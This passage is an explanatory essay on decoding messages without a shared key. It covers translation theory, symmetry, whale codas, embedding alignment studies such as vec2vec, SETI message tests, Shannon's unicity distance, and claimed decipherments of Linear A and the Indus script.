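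Here α has a different meaning. It is the share of all possible texts that are nonsense, up to a half. |*T*| is the number of texts in the source language before the nonsense is removed, and |Θ| is the number of candidate translators. With probability at least 1 − δ:

*error ≤ (6 ÷ α) × (the larger of 1/m and 16/|T|) × ln(6|Θ|/δ)*

The last factor measures how complicated the translation rule is. Suppose the rule is a word-for-word dictionary of 100,000 words, which takes about 190 kilobytes to write down. Suppose also that a tenth of all texts are nonsense and that the source language has 100 billion texts. A billion sentences then bring the limit on the error down to 6.3 per cent. The limit stops falling at about 1 per cent, after about six billion sentences. A rule that needed ten times as many bits would make these limits ten times larger. If the reader has to consider every possible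 way of pairing source texts with translations, the limit is above 100 per cent however long the corpus is.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some translator families, no reader, however intelligent, can beat this limit by more than a constant factor. They note that the error falls with *m* at about the same rate as it would if the reader had example translations to learn from. But their results don't account for the computing time needed to find the best translator.

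### The synthetic experiments

The researchers tested both models on invented languages. For the networks, the reader's language had ten words, with links between half of the pairs, and a program tried every way of matching source words to those ten. The researchers first varied the agreement from 0 to 1 with nine source words, then varied the number of source words from one to ten with the agreement fixed at 0.5. Error fell with more sentences and more agreement, and source languages with more words were easier to translate.

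The experiment on the nonsense model used 100,000 source sentences, a million target sentences and 100,000 random translators. Error again fell as the share of nonsense rose, because each source sentence then eliminates more of the wrong translators. When a tenth of texts are nonsense, each sentence eliminates about a tenth of the remaining wrong translators, so about three of the 100,000 should be left after 100 sentences. When half are nonsense, about one should be left after 17 sentences.

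The experiments agree with the theorems but provide little evidence about real languages, because the invented languages have exactly the random structure that the theorems assume. Trying every assignment of source words to target words is also impossible for vocabularies of realistic size, since nine source words and ten target words already allow 3.6 million assignments.

### What makes a corpus self-bootstrapping

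Based on the two models, a sender should relate each item in the corpus to many others, so an encyclopaedia is better than a collection of poems. An article on salmon can mention what the fish eats, what eats it, where it breeds and how much it weighs, and each statement rules out some wrong readings. The sender should also keep the translation rule simple by using one word for each thing and one order for each kind of sentence. Synonyms and idioms make good prose, but each one gives the reader more to work out.

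The sender should also write about things the reader knows, which is the hardest condition for Shostak's plan to meet. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that every source text has a correct translation that the reader considers possible. This is plausible when translating whale communication into English, because people know a good deal about the sea. They point out that the reverse doesn't hold, since whales don't know what a smartphone is. Extraterrestrials reading the contents of Google's servers would be in the whales' position. The theory suggests that they could translate the parts about stars and chemistry sooner than the parts about mortgages.

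Some gaps may not matter much. The mermaid might translate a conversation about sonar as "(something about echolocation)", and a reader who got "(something about mortgages)" would at least know what it was missing. A translator could also write background notes. If whales measured time in naps, for example, one note explaining this could make hundreds of later sentences understandable. But the paper leaves extending the theory to partly overlapping languages for future work.

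### A corpus that no amount of text can settle

The last condition is a lack of symmetry. Suppose that a language has four words for the points of the compass, KA, BO, TI and DU, and one other word, ZEM. The corpus contains these sentences:

- KA ZEM BO
- BO ZEM TI
- TI ZEM DU
- DU ZEM KA

The reader has guessed that the first four words mean north, east, south and west in some order and that ZEM refers to a quarter turn. KA actually means north and ZEM means "turn clockwise to get to". But KA could equally be east, south or west if the other three directions shift by the same amount, and each of these four readings has a mirror image in which ZEM means "anticlockwise". Of the 48 possible readings, eight fit perfectly. Maximum likelihood gives them the same score, so the reader has a one in eight chance of picking the right one.

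The sender can add a story about someone who walks for a day in each of the directions KA, BO, TI and DU, in that order, and arrives home. All eight readings still fit, as they would for anything else the sender can say with only these directions and turns.

A sentence helps if it ties a direction to something else. If the reader already understands the other words in "the sun rises in BO", BO must be east, and two readings remain. Adding "Most of the land lies KA of the equator" leaves only one, provided the reader has a map of the Earth. A reader at another star couldn't rule out the mirror image from these two sentences. The sender would need to describe something in nature that differs from its reflection, such as certain radioactive decays, whose asymmetry has been known since 1957.

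Most symmetries in real text are only approximate. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of exchanging "left" and "right" throughout. Nearly every sentence would still make sense, but a few would not, such as one about which hand most people write with. If the exchange produced an impossible sentence once in every 10,000, then by their theorem about 53,000 sentences would be enough to choose between the two readings with 99 per cent confidence. A large corpus can therefore resolve near-symmetries, but not exact ones. Their limit for random networks mostly avoids this problem because large random networks almost never have an exact symmetry. Human knowledge isn't random, so a sender should look for symmetries and break them deliberately.

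### Quine and Putnam

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that incompatible translations of a language could fit everything its speakers ever say and do, and that there would be no fact about which was right. He imagined a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as before doesn't help either, because the linguist can translate "same" differently to suit each interpretation.

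Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), argued that even the truth of every sentence in a language doesn't fix what its words refer to. His argument applies to the four English sentences about fish. Let "shark" refer to salmon, "salmon" to herring, "herring" to mysids and "mysid" to sharks. Then let "eats" refer to a relation that holds between salmon and herring, herring and mysids, salmon and salmon, and mysids and sharks. All four sentences remain true, and a reader couldn't detect the change from the text. The same method works for any number of sentences, because one can always adjust the verbs to match the nouns.

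The compass corpus is a mild case of Putnam's problem because its alternative readings are all quite natural. Putnam's own examples involve stranger readings, which the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues excludes by limiting the translator family. In their model of facts as links, the reader can reassign the animals but can't replace "eats" with an artificial relation. A broader family could include such relations, but describing the translator would then take more bits, and the limits on its error would be looser. The philosopher David Lewis defended a similar answer in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), that words refer to natural groupings, such as cats, rather than arbitrary ones.

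This answer depends on the sender and reader finding the same groupings simple, which was also the weak point in Minsky's case for arithmetic. It also doesn't address Putnam's main point, because the theory only matches words with words. A reader who translates "siarc" as "shark" knows what it refers to only because they already link "shark" to an animal. For a mind that had only ever processed symbols, even a perfect translation would connect one text to another without linking either to things in the world.

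The theorems don't refute Quine either, because they define one translation as correct, and he denied that there is only one. But the alternative translations he had in mind do little practical harm. Someone who takes "rabbit" to mean "undetached rabbit part" will still look in the right field, while someone who confuses north with south will walk the wrong way. A designer can reasonably ignore ambiguities like Quine's and concentrate on those that would lead readers to do the wrong thing.

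Goldwasser and colleagues also raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. The reader of a one-way message is more vulnerable to this kind of mistake, because they will never get a reply that could reveal a misreading.

### Codes that no human designed

English and French share ancestors, so they are a weak test of whether the method would work for an alien mind. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) tested it on codes that AI systems had invented. One system saw a photograph and sent a message of six symbols from an alphabet of 64. Another had to use the message to pick out the photograph from among ten. The researchers then gave a translation program the messages and a separate set of English captions for the same photographs, without telling it which caption belonged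 with which message.

The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 on BLEU, depending on how the researchers chose the other nine photographs. These scores are low, but a comparison with Chinese scored only 5.7, and messages from systems that communicated at random scored 0.07. The translations usually named the main object or theme of the picture but missed the details.

The experiment shows that a program can extract some meaning from a code with no human grammar. But the experiment had a lot of common ground built in, because the messages and the captions described the same pictures, and the networks that invented the code had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. Codes from different runs had little in common, so working out one would not give a reader a general way to decode the others.

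### Sperm whales

Sperm whales communicate in codas, short rhythmic patterns of clicks. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the underwater microphones that Project CETI installed in 2022 over a 20-by-20-kilometre area off Dominica collect more than three terabytes of data a month. The project also records sound and video with tags on the whales.

Pilcher (2026), in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*, says scientists are close to decoding animal communication. Research on sperm whales has so far mostly identified units and structure. National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026) reports that some codas (click sequences) function like vowels. Yisraeli (2026), in the Hebrew article *Not Just Single Signals*, describes an AI analysis of thousands of codas from the Caribbean, which found that a whale's codas depended on up to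 ten earlier ones from another whale.

Nobody yet knows what the codas mean. Maier (2026) says in *Listening to the Deep* that biologists have catalogued about 22 types, and that the two most common make up around two thirds of recordings. If those types were the whole vocabulary, the theory would give little hope of translating them from sound alone, because so few types can have only a few relations to one another. The vowels and the long exchanges suggest there may be more to find.

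Without reference translations, researchers would also struggle to tell whether they had decoded a text correctly. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose translating a conversation turn by turn and checking whether the result makes more sense in its original order than when shuffled. They have tried this on human and constructed languages, but not on whale communication.

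Project CETI can use observed events as well as sound. Margherita Bassi (2026), in *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near*, reports that several whales in the eastern Caribbean shortened the gaps between their clicks when vessels were around, and used one pattern more than another. This connects a signal to an event that people can observe, though it doesn't show what the pattern means. The reader of a corpus can make such connections only if the sender includes recordings of events along with the words, or writes about things the reader can observe for itself.

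## Translating between separately trained neural networks

A reader can decipher a corpus from its internal patterns only if the reader's own knowledge has a similar structure. Neural networks allow a harder test of this than English and French do, because researchers can train two networks with different designs, or one on words and the other on pictures, and then check whether their embeddings have anything in common. The numbers usually don't match, so researchers have to compare patterns of similarity, such as whether both networks place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday".

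### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the networks reconstruct the things that cast them. A related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that very different minds will settle on the same concepts.

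Huh and his coauthors give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, which limits how much general-purpose networks can differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should reduce needless differences. The last reason is close to Minsky's argument about arithmetic.

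They also prove convergence for a simplified world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sound. A network receives pairs of observations and learns to tell whether they happened close together or at random times. With enough data and training, the similarity between its embeddings of *a* and *b* becomes:

*similarity = log (P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))) + a constant*

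Suppose lightning makes up 1 per cent of all observations but 20 per cent of those made near thunder. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. The pictures and sounds record the same events, so a network trained on either would arrive at 3, apart from the constant.

The proof doesn't cover observations that lose information, as real ones do. A caption leaves out most of a photograph, and Huh and colleagues give the example that no photograph can easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

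Experiments by Huh and his coauthors partly supported the hypothesis. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. To compare vision with language, the researchers used Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the nearest other pictures according to a vision network and the nearest other captions according to a language network, then counted how many of those pictures and captions belonged together. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers left open whether the gap is due to noise or real differences between the networks.

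### vec2vec

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim about a narrower case, the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They claim that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, such as text, become so alike that a program can learn to translate between their embeddings without matched examples, even when the networks have different designs and training sets.

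Their program, vec2vec, extends the method of matching clouds of words to whole passages. Network A embeds a million passages and network B embeds a different million. To translate from A to B, the program works in three steps:

1. An input adapter for A converts the embedding into a hidden format that both networks share.
2. A central network, which serves both directions, processes the result.
3. An output adapter for B turns it into an embedding like B's own.

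The program trains all these parts together by reducing several kinds of error, called losses:

- *Adversarial loss.* As in word matching, the translator has to fool discriminators, which here also try to tell which network a hidden representation came from.
- *Reconstruction loss.* An embedding that goes into the hidden format and back to its own network's format should come out unchanged.
- *Cycle-consistency loss.* An embedding translated from A to B and back again should also return to where it started.
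- *Vector space preservation loss.* Translation should keep the pattern of similarities between embeddings consistent.

The last loss penalises mistakes that the others can leave unpenalised. If the translator swaps football and chess, and both are equally common, the results still look like real embeddings from B, and translating back undoes the swap. But the embeddings of passages about football are now far from those of passages about stadiums. When Jha and colleagues removed this loss for one pair of networks, correct matches fell from 91 per cent to zero. Removing the cycle-consistency loss had the same effect.

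To test the program, they translated the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the nearest of B's real embeddings belonged to the same passage. The Wikipedia and medical record tests each had 8,192 candidates, and the tweet test had 800. The table shows the range of correct matches across pairs of networks. Networks are "related" if both were built on BERT, an earlier language model.

| Test material | Related networks | Unrelated networks |
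|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions and answers | 99–100% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 91–100% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 46–100% | 1–60% |

The results for unrelated networks are more impressive because comparing their original embeddings without translation found almost no Wikipedia matches. For related networks, the same comparison found nearly every match.

The program was trained only on the Wikipedia material, so the other rows show how well it works on unfamiliar subjects. It did well on most tweets, but for the typical unrelated pair of models it matched only about one medical record in eight. For related pairs, translating the medical records often produced worse matches than using the original embeddings.

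Translation between text networks and CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, was also weaker. Correct matches ranged from 0 to 72 per cent, even though the test used only text. In a test with pictures, the researchers translated captions from a text-only network into CLIP's format and used them to search 5,000 photographs. The right photograph was among the top 16 for 23 per cent of captions, compared with 75 per cent when CLIP embedded the captions itself and 0.3 per cent expected from guessing.

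With a million embeddings from one network but only 10,000 from the other, the program matched 1 per cent of passages. With 50,000 it matched 81 per cent, so a corpus a fifth as long may be almost useless. Training was also unreliable, with only 3 of 15 runs succeeding for one pair of unrelated networks. A reader with no matched examples would need some way to tell which runs had worked.

The experiment was generous to the reader in one respect. Both networks embedded passages from the same collection, so their subjects matched.

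### A rotation is enough

In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) replaced the adversarial training with a method that is easier to follow. It works as follows:

1. Sort each network's embeddings into 20 clusters of similar sentences.
2. Measure how similar the clusters are to one another within each network, then pair the clusters across networks so that the two sets of similarities agree as closely as possible.
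3. Describe every sentence by its similarity to each of the paired clusters. This gives sentences from both networks comparable coordinates.
4. Match each sentence from A with the average of the 50 sentences from B whose coordinates are closest, and calculate the rotation that best fits these rough pairs.
5. Apply the rotation, find better matches and recalculate, many times over.

Because any one clustering may go wrong, the program repeats the first two steps 30 times and combines the results.

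Dar used 60,000 sentences, kept some for testing and divided the rest between the two networks. The method correctly matched 96 to 100 per cent of the test sentences for every pair of text networks, although for one pair it sometimes found a poorer solution that matched about 90 per cent. It ran in less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics processor.

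The success of a rotation is better evidence of similar maps than vec2vec's own results, because a rotation preserves all distances, while a flexible translator might distort one map to fit another. Pairing clusters by their similarities would fail on a symmetrical pattern like the compass corpus. The method's success therefore suggests that human writing is asymmetrical enough to avoid this problem.

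### Aligning people's brains

In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla applied Dar's method to brain scans. The scans came from eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times per photograph. For each person, a separate program learned to turn scans into embeddings, using only that person's data, so that repeated viewings of the same photograph gave similar embeddings.

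The researchers then looked for a rotation between the embeddings of each pair of people, using no photographs that both had seen. They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. After translation, the nearest embedding belonged to the right photograph 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. Mapping everyone's embeddings into one shared space raised this to 82 per cent. The best methods that learned from shared photographs reached 88 to 89 per cent.

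Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also dealt with unreliable runs by producing ten candidate rotations for each pair and keeping those that agreed best across people, since translating from Ann to Bob to Carol should give the same result as translating directly from Ann to Carol. This method needs no matched examples, but it needs a third map, which a sender might be able to supply by including a corpus in a second language.

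The study provides less evidence about unfamiliar minds than its title suggests. The eight brains belong to one species, and the researchers acknowledge that using the same program design for everyone may explain some of the agreement. They also compared the brains with artificial networks, this time using matched photographs for training. The best rotation found the right photograph 29 per cent of the time, and a more flexible method did so 51 per cent of the time. Even with matched examples, the networks fitted a brain less well than the brains fitted one another without them.

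### How much do the maps agree?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that separately trained networks converge "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. Critics think the evidence is much weaker.

One objection is that the networks may agree because people built and trained them in similar ways, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The text networks in the vec2vec experiments are all transformers, the design behind today's language models, and all learned from human writing. Huh and his coauthors concede that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

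Similarity scores can also be misleading. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some scores rise with the size of the networks even when their embeddings are unrelated. On measures that compare whole maps, longer embeddings score higher by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 24-layer networks allow 576, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

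To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture, recalculated the score many times and set a threshold that chance would rarely exceed:

*corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (highest possible score − threshold)*

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. After this correction, the trend towards maps that were similar overall largely disappeared. Networks still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

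Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement about neighbours. The original comparison of vision and language used only 1,024 pictures, so the nearest neighbours were often poor matches. With millions of alternatives, a vision network may match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language network may match the photograph's caption to one about the same model of car.

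When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision networks and those in language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks that both used text, or both used pictures, still scored 0.35 to 0.62. Vision and language networks still agreed when the researchers counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours. The two kinds of network therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions can't explain the whole difference.

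Koepke and colleagues also used 55 models to test the hypothesis's prediction that better language models would keep becoming more like vision networks. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the earlier trend, and the old trend line predicted their scores worse than a simple average would have. The trend partly continued on two measures of ordinary language ability.

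Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the critics go too far in some respects. In one family of language models, the correction for chance turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and they could predict this drop from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of choosing the best match, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that whether whole maps converge remains an open question. They also point out that ten neighbours out of millions are much closer together than ten out of a thousand. This explains at least part of the fall that Koepke's team found, but not all of it, because agreement between networks of the same kind fell much less under the same change.

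*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tries to separate agreement about relations from agreement about distances. To compare relations across the whole map, it links all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then compares the trees. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by the vision and language trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little evidence about the whole map.

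*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects on philosophical grounds that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation, and that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about. The successful translations make pure coincidence unlikely, at least for text networks. The missing criterion is harder to answer because it is Putnam's problem again. Jha's team could extract information from translated emails because they already had a network whose embeddings they knew how to interpret.

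### Other data and other goals

Huh and his coauthors limit their argument to systems that must do many tasks well. They suggest that a program for predicting protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane, and that a narrow task may reward shortcuts that have nothing to do with reality. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) considers the hypothesis for networks that predict the results of actions, and describes this extension as largely unexplored.

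Changing the training objective can alter the map even when the data stay the same. In a simple mathematical model, Shi's team prove that, given enough data, two learners with different objectives will learn the same order of distances but not the same distances. Both would place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday", but a rotation would no longer align their maps exactly. Several of the team's predictions failed on trained networks outside the model's assumptions, so the result shows what can happen and is not a general rule.

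Levy and colleagues translated into English the codes that neural networks used in a picture-guessing game. They varied the nine wrong photographs shown beside the right one, which changed what the code had to distinguish. The table shows how often the receiving network chose correctly and how well the translations matched human captions.

| Wrong photographs | Correct choices | BLEU score |
|---|---|---|
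| Same category (other giraffes) | 70.5% | 7.4 |
| Same broad group (other animals) | 77.4% | 6.1 |
| Chosen at random | 80.2% | 6.9 |
| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 9.2 |

The easiest code to translate was the one that had to separate different categories, as captions also tend to do. Levy's team suspect that in the game with only giraffes, the networks signalled things like camera angle, background and size, which a reader expecting a description of an animal would not look for.

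Even these networks were not very alien, because sender and receiver shared one vision system and so represented the pictures the same way before they invented any code. The codes scored higher than Chinese, but that doesn't show they are easier to translate, because the Chinese test had only about 30,000 images, against 117,000 for the codes. The program also sometimes included details that weren't in the pictures, such as adding "and a mouse" to the description of a picture with no mouse.

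The evidence is strongest for artificial readers trained on human text, which could probably match the structure of a large human corpus even if their designs were unfamiliar. A mind that had learned about the same world through another sense might recognise the broad subjects but confuse similar things within them. The translation experiments with vec2vec, mini-vec2vec and invented codes all used networks trained on human text or photographs, so they can't show whether a mind that had learned from neither would match even the broad subjects.

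## Testing a message and recognising a false reading

The most direct way to test a message is to give it to people who don't know the code, but designers have rarely done this. In *Testing SETI Message Designs*, the planetary scientist Michael Busch and the physicist Rachel Reddick write that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested the Arecibo message or the Cosmic Call.

### Busch and Reddick's blind test

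Busch composed a message and Reddick tried to decode it. The message was 113,960 quads (digits from 0 to 3) long. Busch repeated the content three times on average, so without the repeats it was about 75 kilobits. Reddick's copy was missing the first 10 to 20 per cent of the message, as if she had tuned in late, and about 2 per cent of the rest. Her only hint was that the message didn't use the picture format of earlier transmissions.

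Reddick worked mostly with pencil and paper, and used search-and-replace to fill in the words she had solved. Two strings, 00000000 and 00010000, were far more common than any others and occurred in almost equal numbers. The second often came directly before the first, but never directly after it. Brackets follow the same pattern, because a closing bracket comes directly before an opening one when one statement ends and the next begins, but nobody writes an empty pair. She concluded that 00000000 was "(" and 00010000 was ")".

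These delimiters divided the message into short statements:

- ( 10000003 01000001 10000003 )
- ( 10022133 01000001 10022133 )
- ( 10000001 01000100 20000001 )

The word 01000001 stood between matching numbers, so it probably meant "equals", and 01000100 stood between different numbers. The message also equated 10000000 with 20000000. This makes sense if the leading digit shows whether a number is positive or negative, since zero and minus zero are the same. From there Reddick worked through arithmetic, decimal fractions and the quadratic formula. One line gives the constant e as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828, but another correctly gives e squared as 7.38906, so a careful reader could correct the mistake.

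She found the step from mathematics to physics the hardest. Busch had no room for pictures, so he started, like the designers of the Cosmic Call, with ratios such as the proton's mass divided by the electron's. He then defined the Planck units, which combine the speed of light, the gravitational constant and Planck's constant. One line defines the Planck mass as the square root of h × c ÷ G. A line like this contains four names for physical quantities and no measured number, so it helps only a reader who recognises the formula. Freudenthal, by contrast, tried to introduce one new word at a time.

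The rest was easier once Reddick had the units. Busch defined particles, then isotopes, then molecules. Reddick recognised the formulas for hydrogen, water and oxygen and used them to decode the rest of the chemistry faster, a shortcut Busch hadn't planned. The last blocks give the Sun's mass, temperature, radius, power and composition, and describe eight planets, one of which has a lot of oxygen in its atmosphere, a possible sign of life. Reddick decoded all of this correctly after about twelve hours of work.

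The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reader, who already knew what the Sun was made of. If only one physicist in twenty could decode the message, a single volunteer would still have a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Busch and Reddick also gave the message to five undergraduates, who each spent no more than an hour on it. Three found the brackets, and two of those also worked out "equals", "does not equal" and the whole numbers.

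For comparison, Reddick tried one of the Cosmic Call messages, which was trivial to decipher because she only had to adjust the width of her text editor's window until the pictures appeared. Busch's message contains about as much information as the first twelve Cosmic Call pictures in two fifths of the space, so a designer has to choose between brevity and ease of reading.

### Larger trials

Drake tested an early version of the Arecibo picture in 1962. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* recounts that he sent it to the nine other participants in a conference at Green Bank, West Virginia. Only Bernard Oliver replied, with a string of bits that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass. Oliver obviously understood the format, but his reply doesn't show how much of the content he understood. About a year later, an electronics engineer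 saw the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers and solved it.

The astrophysicist René Heller ran a much larger trial in 2016. On 26 April he posted 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook and invited anyone to decode them. The seven-page message included pictures of an alien, its telescope and its home. Each picture had two binary numbers above it, one for a length and one for a time. Solvers had to answer six questions, such as how tall the aliens were (2.45 metres) and how long they lived (180 years).

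By the deadline on 3 June, Heller had received 305 replies, including questions, insults and reports of unrelated contact with aliens. Seventy-one people, two of them still at school, sent 66 correct solutions. About half had worked independently. Most answers were wrong before 7 May and right afterwards. Around that date, someone posted a spoiler on Reddit and Heller published three hints, one of which gave the prime factors.

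His questions also revealed part of the answer. Anyone who reads "What is the typical body height of our interstellar counterparts?" knows that the message includes a body and a number for its height. Heller acknowledges that people might not connect the numbers with the right properties without such questions. On the page with a sine wave, where the questions didn't help, many people thought the time value was the wave's period, but he had meant the signal's 50-year journey to Earth.

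A Sign in Space, a project led by the artist Daniela de Paulis, gave its readers less help. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent a simulated alien message to Earth. According to ESA, the European Space Agency, an online community of 5,000 people extracted it from the raw radio data in ten days. The message was an image of white dots on a black background, and people proposed hundreds of interpretations.

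Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli solved it in June 2024. His explanation appears in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, by de Paulis. The dots were the starting position of a cellular automaton that divides the picture into two-by-two blocks of squares. If a block contains exactly one dot, the dot moves anticlockwise to the next corner. The blocks shift between steps, so dots can travel across the picture. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots form diagrams of five amino acids, which break up at the next step. In the diagrams, clusters of one, six, seven and eight dots stand for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen.

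Chaffin had good reason to think his solution was right, because a wrong rule would almost never turn scattered dots into five chemical diagrams. AccuWeather's *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* reports that the designers later confirmed it. Yet nobody knows what the imaginary senders wanted to say about amino acids. ESA suggests that it could be a peaceful message or a recipe for destruction. There may be no intended purpose to find, since de Paulis says in Green Bank Observatory's *A Sign in Space* that she wanted to encourage multiple interpretations.

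All these tests are flawed because the sender and reader are both human. Heller notes that a realistic test would need two civilisations that had developed astronomy independently, and Earth has only one. Reddick had learned the same physics as Busch, and the chemist friend Chaffin showed his diagrams to had learned to draw molecules the same way as the designers. Failure is therefore more informative than success. If people with the sender's education can't find the delimiters, a stranger probably won't either, but if they can, a stranger may still fail. Using AI language models as readers doesn't remove the flaw, because they were trained on human writing, possibly including the published solutions.

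### How much text rules out a wrong reading

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how to calculate the chance that a wrong solution looks right. He introduced the unicity distance, the length of coded text at which a codebreaker with unlimited time should expect to find only one sensible solution.

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, using the same replacements throughout. For English, the calculation goes as follows:

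1. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. The base-2 logarithm of this number, written H(K), is 88.4 bits.
2. If all letters were equally likely in every position, each would carry 4.7 bits. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1.5. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy, *D*.
3. Out of all possible strings of *N* letters, only a fraction 2^(−*DN*) is therefore sensible English.
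4. Decoding with a wrong key gives a more or less random string. The number of wrong keys that produce sensible English by accident is therefore about 2^(H(K) − *DN*).

This number falls to one when *N* = H(K) ÷ *D*, which is 88.4 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters.

| Letters of coded text | Wrong keys expected to give sensible English |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 22 million |
| 28 | 0.4 |
| 40 | about one in a trillion |

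Many of the 22 million keys give the same reading, because they differ only in letters that don't appear in the text. Still, Shannon reported that codebreakers can usually find several solutions for a 20-letter text, but a 30-letter text nearly always has only one. Someone who claims to have read the Indus script points out in Popular Archaeology's *Cracking the Indus Script* that crosswords work for the same reason. If any string of letters were a word, the crossing letters would rule nothing out.

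The formula assumes that the reader applies one fixed key throughout. Redundancy is lost if the reader can choose among several values each time a sign appears, for instance by adding whichever vowels make a word. With four choices per sign, redundancy falls from 3.2 bits to 1.2 and the unicity distance rises to about 74 letters. With ten choices, no redundancy is left, and the reader can find something sensible in any text, however long. Someone who allows that many choices could translate thousands of inscriptions without any evidence that the translations are right.

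### How Linear B passed the test

An ancient script is harder to read than a cipher because the reader may not know the language. Every ancient language deciphered so far has needed an anchor, according to Stuff South Africa's *Cracking the code* (2026), and for Linear B it was Greek. Michael Ventris, who deciphered Linear B, had expected its language to be related to Etruscan, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain his finding that it was Greek.

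The best evidence for Ventris's sound values came from a text he hadn't used to work them out. In 1953 the archaeologist Carl Blegen applied them to a tablet from Pylos. Next to a drawing of tripods, the signs spelled *ti-ri-po-de*. Next to drawings of vessels with four handles, three handles and none, they spelled Greek words for "four-handled", "three-handled" and "without handles". Ventris had not seen the tablet, so he could not have adjusted the values to produce these matches.

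Language Log's *Toward the decipherment of Harappan* describes a program that matched 67.3 per cent of Linear B's words to Greek equivalents in two to three hours. However, the researchers told the program to match the words with Greek, whereas Ventris had to discover that the language was Greek.

### Linear A and the Indus script

Linear A, a script from Crete older than Linear B, shares about 60 syllable signs with it, so scholars can guess how to pronounce much of Linear A but not what it means. In AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), a blogger who knows Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, reports that Di Mino has read the script as an extinct Semitic language, a forerunner of biblical Hebrew. Di Mino used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build programs for searching the inscriptions.

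His main insight concerned a word that appears in prayers at five sanctuaries and includes sign 301, whose sound is unknown. If the sign is "na", the word contains the consonants N-W-Y, a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". He has also proposed readings for 39 other signs and translations of 408 terms.

A match like this could easily be an accident. Linear B distinguishes twelve consonants, so a reader can try twelve values for the unknown one. If one in ten combinations of three consonants were a real Semitic root, there would be a 72 per cent chance that at least one of the twelve attempts produced a root. The inscriptions from the five sanctuaries add little evidence, because they contain forms of the same verb. The meaning also has to suit a prayer, which makes an accident less likely, but many verbs would suit one.

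The reading "na" would be more convincing if it also made sense in words Di Mino hadn't used to choose it. He also says his work settles the sounds of five unread signs in Linear B. Specialists can check those sounds against a language they know. In June 2026, linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing his claims. In September, Stuff South Africa still described Linear A as a puzzle.

Scholars have even less evidence for deciphering the Indus script, which comes from what is now Pakistan and north-west India. A typical inscription has about five signs, there is no bilingual text, and nobody knows what language the script's users spoke. Some scholars doubt that the signs record a language at all, and *Indus Signs as Merchant Marks* (2025) treats them as marks that supported trade. On 24 November 2026, Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he had used Claude to read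 nearly two thirds of the inscriptions.

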